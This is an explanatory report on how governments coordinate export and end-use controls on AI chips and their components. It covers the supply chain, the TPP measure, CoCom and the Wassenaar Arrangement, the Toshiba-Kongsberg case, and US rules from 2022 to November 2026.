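# Multilateral Coordination of Export and End-Use Controls on AI Chips and Components

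## What are AI chips, who makes them, and what is an export control?

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. An export control is a rule that requires a firm to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the United States first restricted chipmaking equipment and sales to particular Chinese companies, and since October 2022 it has restricted advanced AI chips broadly. No single country makes these chips from start to finish, and most cross several borders before they are used. American controls therefore depend on whether other governments align their own restrictions with them and help trace goods after a sale.

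The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces controls on civilian goods with military uses, gives a military reason for them. It said one revision of the rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The December 2024 rules had a wider aim. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, they were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Critics, including Nvidia's management, object that a ban hands the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers and so funds the rivals it is meant to hold back. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, adds that the costs fall unevenly on allied economies, whose firms often rely on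 Chinese customers.

### From design to data centre

A typical AI server of recent years is a metal cabinet containing eight H100 chips, which Nvidia designs in California. Google, Amazon and AMD, also American, design their own chips, as does Huawei in China. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that Nvidia's chips made up about half of that total but supplied over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The designers depend on specialised design software and on reusable blocks of circuitry that they license from other firms. *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists both among the things a country needs to make such chips.

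Nvidia designs the H100 but relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to manufacture it. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. In this step, it makes the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the die's finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Other tools come from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research and from Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron.

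The logic die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. HBM is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judges that it was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the logic die in a single package.

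Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into cabinets with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, in Taiwan and at plants abroad, and American companies such as Supermicro and Dell sell servers under their own names. The largest buyers, mostly American cloud companies, buy directly from the server makers. Smaller buyers go through distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro in the United States, or through resellers further down the supply chain.

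Most AI chips end up in American data centres. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made there. Most of those Chinese-made chips come from Huawei, whose Ascend series accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain because American controls reduced its access to TSMC.

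Only a few firms work at the early stages of the AI chip supply chain. One company makes the lithography machines, one fabricates nearly all the chips, and three supply the memory, so a government that wants to stop a sale at these stages has very few firms to instruct. Once the chips are in servers, many sellers hold them, and they are portable and valuable. The H100's release price was $34,000, so the eight in one server come to about $270,000.

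### Measuring computing power

Regulators need a number that separates a restricted chip from an ordinary one. The American measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiply-accumulate steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The maker adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

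An H100 can do about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800, usually rounded to 16,000. It runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip many zeros, but the formula uses only the dense rate. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a Vanguard USA article relaying TechCrunch's reporting, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

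In the 2025 text, the strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's score. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into this category if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more small, dense chips.

TPP works well for rules about individual chips, but for totals analysts prefer H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate for dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips, dividing total TPP by 16,000 gives nearly the same answer.

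Both measures are based on specifications and can differ greatly from real performance, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips can pass data to one another. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. One shipment may be much more useful to its recipient than another with the same H100-equivalent total.

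### Licences and the three kinds of control

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter describes the goods, the buyer, the destination and the intended use, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a formality, depending on how officials judge applications. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that before January 2026, a chip above the American thresholds could go to China only with a licence "that was unlikely to be granted". Since then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications case by case for chips within a newer set of limits. Under the BIS (2026) rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United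 States, a third-party laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves, and the recipient must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Different controls have different triggers for requiring a licence. A list-based control depends on what the item is and where it is going. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) include a numbered list of controlled goods. An exporter finds the item there, checks the destination against a country chart, and then looks for an exception that would lift the requirement. For HBM, for example, the 2025 text requires a licence to send stacked memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the group under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

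An end-user control depends on who will receive or own the item. For example, the Paris subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing needs a licence for advanced AI chips because of its parent, even though France is not in Group D:5. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023 and, after some confusion in the industry, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, as reported in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

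An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, whatever the country. The newest example took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters in Group D:5 or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 94 of the eight-chip servers described above. The rule also depends on who the data centre's customers are, which in practice blurs the boundary between end use and end user.

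These last two kinds of control can also cover goods that are on no list. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) strengthened its power to stop unlisted items, including those already in transit, when it sees an unacceptable risk that someone will use them in, or divert them to, certain weapons-related activities.

### How goods move

US export law treats a server's movements differently depending on where they start and end. The definitions below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* as of August 2026. The regulations cover all US-origin goods, wherever they are, and some goods that foreign firms make with American technology.

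If a company in Texas sends a server to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Shenzhen, that is a re-export, which needs its own authorisation under American law even though neither the sender nor the recipient is in the United States. If the buyer instead sells the server to another firm across town, or keeps it and puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, which can also require a licence under American law. Customs officers normally don't see these transfers because nothing crosses a border.

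In transit, goods pass through a country on the way to somewhere else. In transshipment, a carrier unloads them at an intermediate port and reloads them onto another ship or aircraft. American law treats both as part of an export to the final destination, so a server that travels through Singapore to Shenzhen counts as an export to China, whatever port the paperwork lists first. The current regulation mentions only transit, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) text also named transshipment and treated the two alike. In a re-export, by contrast, the goods have really reached their first destination before being sent on, a distinction that dishonest shippers have an incentive to obscure.

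### Diversion, backfill and leakage

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, use or country that its authorisation does not cover. It can happen through re-export, in-country transfer or a false initial declaration. Backfill, which is usually legal, happens when firms in another country make sales that replace those a control has stopped. Leakage is the total amount of restricted goods or computing power that still reaches the barred buyer, through diversion or other suppliers.

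Suppose firms in country A used to sell country C 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, and A now bans the trade. In the first year, smugglers move 10,000 through a third country and nobody else offers C anything comparable, so leakage is 10,000. In the second year, leakage could rise to 30,000 if smugglers triple their traffic, or if smuggling stays at 10,000 and a firm in country B, where the sale is legal, backfills another 20,000. C gets the same computing power either way, but A needs different remedies. Inspections in the third country could reduce smuggling, but only B's government can stop B's sales. Even if B adopted the same ban, some of its 20,000 might return as smuggled goods, so a fall in backfill alone does not prove that leakage has fallen by as much.

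For finished AI chips, diversion is the larger worry, because the leading designers outside China are American. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. For memory and chipmaking tools, where South Korean, Japanese and Dutch firms compete with American ones, backfill is at least as serious. Park notes that exports of chipmaking equipment to China surged before the United States persuaded Japan to restrict its exports in 2023, though such a surge can also include Chinese factories stocking up before an expected ban. Chips that China makes for itself, such as Huawei's, are neither diversion nor backfill, but they add to China's supply, so a complete account of what the controls achieve has to include them.

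### Producer countries and transit countries

A producer country is a state whose firms make AI chips, memory, chipmaking tools or their parts. The main ones outside China are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A transit country is one that controlled goods pass through, or first arrive in, before going elsewhere. Such trade can be lawful. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and many of those chips stayed in local data centres. BIS's November 2026 rule nevertheless named these four countries and Brazil as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

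Some places both make the hardware and handle shipments or payments for hardware that will be used elsewhere. Taiwan fabricates the chips and builds many of the servers, and its trading companies also ship finished servers to third countries. Singapore hosts memory and chipmaking plants, including Micron's, and foreign companies also take delivery there of hardware they will run elsewhere, or only pay for it there. Governments in this position have to police both what their own factories sell and where other countries' goods go after they arrive.

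## How have states agreed on export controls since the Cold War?

Only a national government can refuse an export licence or prosecute a smuggler, but its refusal achieves little if a foreign firm makes the sale instead. In 1949, Western governments set up a standing arrangement to prevent such sales to the Soviet bloc. They also faced the question of whether one state may block another's sale, which is still central to disputes over AI chips and chipmaking tools.

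### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, met in Paris from 1949 to 1994. By 1994, its members were the United States and 16 allies, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty basis, and Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, a 2026 essay on chipmaking tools, calls it voluntary and informal.

Members kept common lists of arms, atomic-energy goods and industrial goods with military uses. Any member could veto adding a technology to the arms or industrial list, or relaxing an existing control, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Members could also veto individual sales. If a French firm had an order from Poland for a listed computer, for example, the French government would ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection was enough to block it. After the Soviet invasion of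 Afghanistan, the United States refused for most of the 1980s to agree to exceptions for the Soviet Union. For less sensitive goods, each government could approve the sale itself and inform the others.

A CoCom veto carried political weight but no legal force. Each government wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and ran its own investigations, so a determined member could ignore the others. Britain did so in 1957, when it stopped applying the stricter list that CoCom then kept for China. The United States had some leverage because, according to Just Security, the Battle Act of 1951 let it end military, economic and financial aid to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc.

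### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could cut along nine axes at once, precisely enough to shape propellers that make little noise under water. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the electronic controllers. CoCom's lists barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine described a simpler model in its licence application, which Japanese officials approved.

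Nobody asked CoCom to approve the sale as an exception, so the other members had no chance to veto it. The committee learned of the sale around the end of 1985 from a former employee of a trading company that helped arrange it. CoCom had no inspectors and had to rely on the Japanese government to investigate, which at first accepted the company's denial. The case became a scandal only in 1987, after American officials pressed it.

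Japan then prosecuted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees, barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year and lengthened the prison terms in its export law. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 the US Congress banned federal purchases from Toshiba and Kongsberg for three years, and banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. How much harder is disputed, because the Soviet navy had begun to make its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

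The sale went through because one country's licensing office believed a false description of the goods. The members had already agreed on the list, so a better list would not have prevented it. The remedies also came from individual countries, and the strongest came from one that had neither made nor licensed the goods.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 founding members, according to its own history. Russia was among them. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members.

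The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), cited here as amended by 2002, set out the rules. Members undertake to control everything on two common lists, one of arms and one of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They review the lists regularly and take all decisions by consensus, so any member can block a new entry. A WTO summary describes the commitments as politically binding, and they take legal effect only when each state writes them into its own law. France, Russia and Ukraine recorded from the start that they regarded the dual-use list as a reference list to help them select goods.

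Wassenaar differs most from CoCom on licensing. The decision to allow or refuse a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. CoCom's veto, which let any member block another's exports, had depended on a shared adversary, the Soviet Union. Wassenaar included Russia, and its members agreed that it would not be "directed against any state or group of states", so they had little reason to let others veto their trade.

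Members now report licensing decisions to each other instead of holding a veto over each other's exports. For ordinary dual-use goods, they report refusals in aggregate twice a year. For a sensitive subset, they report each refusal separately, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, and name the buyer, the stated use and the reason. They also report, in aggregate, the sensitive licences they have granted. If a member approves a sensitive sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it must tell all the members within 60 days.

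Suppose the Netherlands refuses to license the sale of a sensitive machine to a Chinese buyer, and Japan then approves the same sale. The Netherlands could have objected beforehand under CoCom's procedure for the Soviet bloc, but under the Wassenaar Arrangement it may not learn of the Japanese licence for up to two months, possibly after the machine has shipped. Members' reports of such licences cover only sales to non-members. Russia is a member, so it is entitled to receive the reports, and sales to it are not covered.

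Russia's membership became a much larger problem after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the list since then. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) says only that Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult and kept the number of changes in 2024 small. The members' exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily establish who blocked what. Members still seem able to agree on changes that don't much affect anyone's interests. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, cameras and seabed-surveying equipment, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance.

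### Why Wassenaar did not produce the AI chip controls

The Russian veto is only part of the explanation. In October 2022, the United States imposed its chip controls alone, without waiting for Wassenaar, and then sought partners, as Rogowsky (2026) recounts in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*. An agreed entry would have needed Russia's consent eight months into its invasion of Ukraine, which helps explain the choice.

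Even if Wassenaar members had agreed to list AI chips, the United States would not have got what it wanted, which was for members to refuse licences for particular countries, above all China. A listing requires members to demand an export licence but leaves them free to grant it. A listing also describes goods, whereas the American rules also depend on who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chips. Taiwan is not a member, so it would have had no duty to apply the listing to TSMC.

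The older measure of computing power, Adjusted Peak Performance, was also a poor fit for AI chips. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), it counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or longer, which suits scientific supercomputers. AI chips do most of their work on much shorter numbers, so the American rules needed TPP.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

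Governments that could not add an item at Wassenaar could still write the same technical description into their own laws. The largest early example targeted Russia itself. By September 2024 a coalition of more than 38 countries was coordinating export controls against it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). The coalition used customs codes to cover even low-technology consumer goods.

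In 2023, after an understanding with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan announced matching controls on chipmaking tools. Neither government named China. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* explains that their laws made this harder for them than for the United States, because both countries' control systems largely follow the Wassenaar lists. The Dutch government relied partly on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights if it notifies the European Commission. Japan invoked its foreign trade law's general aim of maintaining peace and security, and applied its controls to all destinations.

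A national list in one EU state does not automatically bind the other 26. Article 10 allows the other states to require licences for goods on that list. The Commission publishes a compilation of national lists to help them do so, most recently in July 2026 (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026). A company refused in one member state may therefore still find a supplier in another that has not acted.

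The United States tried to give such parallel controls a common framework in September 2024. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to export certain chipmaking tools, quantum computing items, metal 3D-printing equipment and technology for an advanced transistor design to any destination. A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, lifts that requirement for countries that have adopted equivalent controls on the same item, which spares their firms the American paperwork. Where a licence is still needed, officials presume approval for a group of partner countries and refusal for China. BIS acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet adopted these controls, and said the United States would still seek to add them there, as US law requires.

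The exception covers different countries for different items. As of 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) listed thirteen countries besides the United States as eligible for the transistor technology, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, but only six for one of the quantum entries. South Korea and Taiwan, both central to chip production, were not eligible for any item on the list. The list did not include AI chips, so at that stage the framework aligned controls on some of the means of making advanced chips, while other rules covered the chips themselves.

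The European Union went further and put controls on its common dual-use list that the international regimes had not adopted. The Commission could amend the list only to reflect commitments that member states had accepted as members of those regimes or through treaties, so Russia could keep an item off the list by blocking it at Wassenaar. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed that member states accept the blocked controls among themselves and that it treat their acceptance as the necessary commitment. All 27 member states accepted the controls on 23 May 2025. The resulting list took effect that November, with entries for quantum computers, chipmaking tools and very powerful chips. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual use technologies* relays a *Financial Times* report that this was the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the Commission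 had acted without international consensus.

A second round took effect on 20 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the 2025 entries covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The new entries add data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density (TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic die) is at least 5.92. The EU and American thresholds are close but not identical. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and 1,000 square millimetres of advanced logic die has a density of 5. It would fall outside the EU entries but into the strictest American category, which in the 2025 text starts at a TPP of 4,800 regardless of density.

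The EU now has common rules on which chips need an export licence, but the national authorities of its 27 member states still decide whether to grant one, as under Wassenaar.

### Proposals for a new body

Governments with separate control lists take time to match them, and buyers can stock up while legislation is being finished. That delay is one reason Just Security argues for a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which would start with chipmaking tools and later extend along the semiconductor supply chain. Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" within a wider effort to align the G7, with common lists, shared licence data and joint diplomacy towards countries outside it. Sharing licence data would fix a weakness of Wassenaar by letting governments see a competing application before anyone approved it.

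Supporters also argue that common rules would benefit producers. Firms in each country would lose the same sales to China, so none could profit from another's restraint. If allied controls matched American ones, the United States would have less need to apply its own law to goods made abroad, a practice allies resent.

Two bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in late April 2026 aim to align allies' export controls with those of the United States. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to seek aligned controls with allies. The MATCH Act would have the Commerce Department extend American jurisdiction over chipmaking tools from allied countries that fail to align within 240 days. The Dutch cabinet opposes the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty and fears Chinese retaliation. In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from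 complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified, so a toolmaker such as ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

CoCom also faced easier conditions than the proposed body would. Losing Soviet trade was a modest loss for most Western firms, while China is a major customer of the companies whose sales a new body would restrict. In the early 1950s, Washington could also threaten to withdraw aid that its allies depended on. A formal body would have to work out how to include Taiwan, which none of the other proposed members recognises as a state.

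The hardest thing to agree on is a veto over one another's exports. Leaving Russia out would speed up changes to the control lists, but it would not stop one member from approving a sale that another had refused. That would require all members, including the United States, to accept limits on their own licensing. Rogowsky records that in 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements on chip-design software as part of a bargain over rare-earth magnets, and approved sales of some Nvidia and AMD chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Under CoCom's procedure, any ally could have objected to such sales. An American administration seems unlikely to agree to that, and allies have less reason to bind themselves if it will not.

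No such body was operating at the end of November 2026. Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, sets out shared aims but has no licensing authority. Wassenaar remains the only standing forum with a general list of dual-use goods. Its members, including Russia, are due to meet in Vienna in December 2026, with South Korea as chair.

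## How do US rules reach chips made and held abroad?

Taiwanese companies make nearly all leading-edge AI chips and many of the servers that hold them. Most of this trade would fall outside US export law if the law covered only goods leaving the United States. The United States therefore applies its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to some goods that foreign companies make and sell abroad without shipping them through US territory.

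### How a foreign-made product comes under American law

Lawyers call anything the regulations govern "subject to the EAR". Mondaq's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes And Renames Descriptions Of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022) lists four ways an item can qualify. American-made goods qualify wherever they are, and so does anything that leaves or passes through the United States. Goods made abroad qualify if they contain more than a "de minimis" (negligible) share of controlled American content, or if they are the "foreign direct product" of certain American technology, software or equipment.

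Under the de minimis test, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. American content counts only if it would itself need a licence for that destination. Suppose a German firm sells a $200,000 machine to a Chinese customer. If the machine contains $40,000 of such American parts, the share is 20% and the machine is outside the EAR. With $60,000, the share is 30% and the firm needs to check whether American law requires a licence. The test works badly for AI chips, because a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan may contain few parts of American origin even though Nvidia designed it in California.

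The foreign direct product rule covers chips made and held abroad because it depends on how a product was made, not on the parts inside. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rule can cover goods with no American content if they come directly from American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. TSMC uses American chipmaking tools and its customers use American design software, so practically every advanced chip meets at least one of these conditions.

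The foreign direct product rule could cover most of the world's electronics, so each version applies only to certain goods and certain destinations or buyers. The original dates from 1959. In August 2020 BIS added a version for foreign-made goods in deals involving Huawei, which cut the company off from much of what TSMC could make for it. The version for AI chips covers goods listed under the US export control entries for advanced computing, and since January 2025 it has applied to every destination.

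Those entries are 3A090, which covers chips, and 4A090, which covers computers, including servers, that contain the controlled chips. In 3A090, paragraph (a) is the strictest category described earlier, paragraph (b) covers a band of less powerful data-centre chips, and paragraph (c) covers HBM. Many servers also encrypt data and so already have a number under the encryption entries. Exporters add the suffix ".z" to that number if the server contains a controlled chip, so that the chip rules apply as well.

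Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on its control list entry, its destination, the buyer, and often what the seller knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, as National Law Review notes, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The November 2026 rule adds a stricter test for data centres abroad. If the data centre cannot or will not show how it checks its customers, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt.

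### One server, three countries

Suppose that in December 2026 a Taiwanese company assembles a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which TSMC fabricated in Taiwan and have a TPP of about 36,000 each. It sells the server to a Malaysian company, which resells it to a Chinese firm.

The chips fall under 3A090(a) and the server under 4A090 or a ".z" entry. Because TSMC used American tools, the server is subject to the EAR as a foreign direct product, regardless of how much American content it contains. US law treats its shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia as a re-export, even though the server has never been in the United States.

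Before 19 November 2026, the Taiwanese seller in practice needed an American licence to sell to a Malaysian buyer only if the buyer's ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country, or if the seller knew that the server was going on to one of those countries. The seller now needs a licence for any Malaysian buyer without an American headquarters or parent.

If the Malaysian company then sends the server to Shenzhen, that is another re-export and needs its own licence, which officials would refuse by default for a chip as powerful as the B200. If the company instead delivers the server to the Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. It also needs a licence, both because it takes place in Malaysia and because the subsidiary has a Chinese parent.

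A Malaysian company that resells without a licence breaks American law, even if it has never dealt with an American. The Taiwanese seller also breaks that law if it knew of the plan. The Chinese firm may also have been the real customer from the start, with the Malaysian company merely placing the order. Since 2023, American law has restricted sales "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that those words always covered a Chinese firm buying indirectly, and invites companies that read them more narrowly to report their own violations.

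American officials cannot seize a server in Malaysia without Malaysia's help. They can make it harder for the seller or reseller to buy American technology in future, for example by putting it on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. The new licence requirement also lets officials examine the buyer before the server leaves Taiwan, while they can still refuse the licence. But they rely on what the applicant tells them, as Japan's licensing office did in the Toshiba Machine case.

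### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2024

Before October 2022, a Chinese company that was not on an American list could often buy what Huawei could not. The October 2022 rules created the entries for chips and computers and extended the foreign direct product rule to both, so these goods needed a licence for China regardless of the buyer. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* describes two further measures. One required licences for any item subject to the EAR that would go into certain Chinese chip factories or supercomputers. The other barred Americans anywhere from supporting some of those factories, even when no American goods were involved.

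The 2022 threshold applied only to chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, and sold it legally in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for link speed and added the density test described earlier.

The 2023 revision also addressed diversion. Over the previous year, BIS had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It therefore extended the licence requirement to more than 40 destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) reports that officials would presume approval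 for most of them and refusal for China and the rest of Group D:5. The same revision introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese firm could no longer avoid needing a licence by ordering through its Singapore office.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not among those destinations. A data centre there could still import AI chips without a licence unless it had a Chinese parent, which helps explain how these countries became leading importers. Some of their data centres rented computing power to Chinese firms, which appeared lawful at the time.

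The controls also did little to restrict memory until December 2024. A Chinese designer could buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korea and package it with its own processors. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the December rules created a control for HBM and widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. A foreign-made tool could now come under American law if it contained any American-origin chip, and BIS told exporters to presume that all such tools did. The tool rules could therefore cover almost any chipmaking machine in the world, but they covered most types only when the buyer was one of 16 Chinese companies that BIS had designated. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese but some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean, so the measures were a problem for allied governments as well as for China.

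### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had added countries as problems appeared, but this one required a licence for AI chips worldwide and then relaxed the requirement by destination. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) says the rule was meant to spread AI to acceptable users while keeping it from strategic competitors.

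The rule put countries in three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies could buy almost freely. The bottom tier was China and the other countries under an arms embargo, and officials would by default refuse licences for exports to them. The middle tier was everyone else, including Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and more than half of the EU's member states. Most middle-tier countries faced a ceiling on imports, initially 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Beyond that, their buyers would need special status from BIS. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count toward the ceiling. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed AI models.

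A worldwide ceiling would have limited how many chips a smuggler could divert through any one middle-tier country, even if officials had not yet noticed a problem there. But it would have limited honest buyers equally, and it divided the EU despite its single internal market. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records protests from industry and US partners. In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

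BIS did not formally remove the rule until 19 November 2026, so for 18 months companies had to guess which parts of the written regulations still applied. That uncertainty caused the confusion over Chinese firms' subsidiaries that BIS cleared up in May 2026. The repeal abolished the tiers, the ceilings and the control on model weights. But BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which is why the Taiwanese server above came under US law as soon as its maker built it.

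### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced the worldwide framework with narrower controls. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, it uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence". According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

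The rule requires a licence to send AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. A separate part of the rule, on renting computing power to Chinese firms, applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States.

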